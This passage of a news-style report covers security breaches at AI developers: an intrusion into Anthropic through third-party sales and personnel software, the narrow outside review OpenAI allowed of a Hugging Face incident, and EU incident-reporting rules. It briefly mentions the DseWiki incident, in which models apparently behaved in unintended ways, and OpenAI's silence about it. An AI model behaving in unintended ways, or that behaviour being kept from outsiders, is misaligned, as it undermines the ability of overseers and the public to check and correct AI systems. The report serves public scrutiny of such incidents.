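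Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems through software for sales and personnel records, only weeks after the company had described its August security reforms. Infobae argues that AI developers build their models behind strong defences but pay salaries and schedule meetings with the same software as ordinary businesses.

After that intrusion, Anthropic shut down the affected services and restored them only after its suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site that relayed the *Washington Post*'s report. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Post*, called the discovery serious and said Anthropic could have handled outside software much better. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and said it had no sign that anyone else had used the same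 flaws. Darin Fredde of the security firm Ridge Security praised Anthropic for detecting and containing some of the activity, but told TechRadar that an independent party should verify that the routes are closed.

People have also criticized how little outsiders can check. OpenAI invited three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident. It gave them a few days in its offices and limited their review to roughly the week of the breach, Nolan reports. The review did not cover the separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which is more relevant to whether someone could steal from the company. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like these depend on the developer's goodwill for future access. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its main findings.

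When criticized for its silence about DseWiki, OpenAI said that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways, and said it would publish its own framework. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. Such a deadline can make developers disclose an incident sooner after they discover it, but it does not help them discover it.
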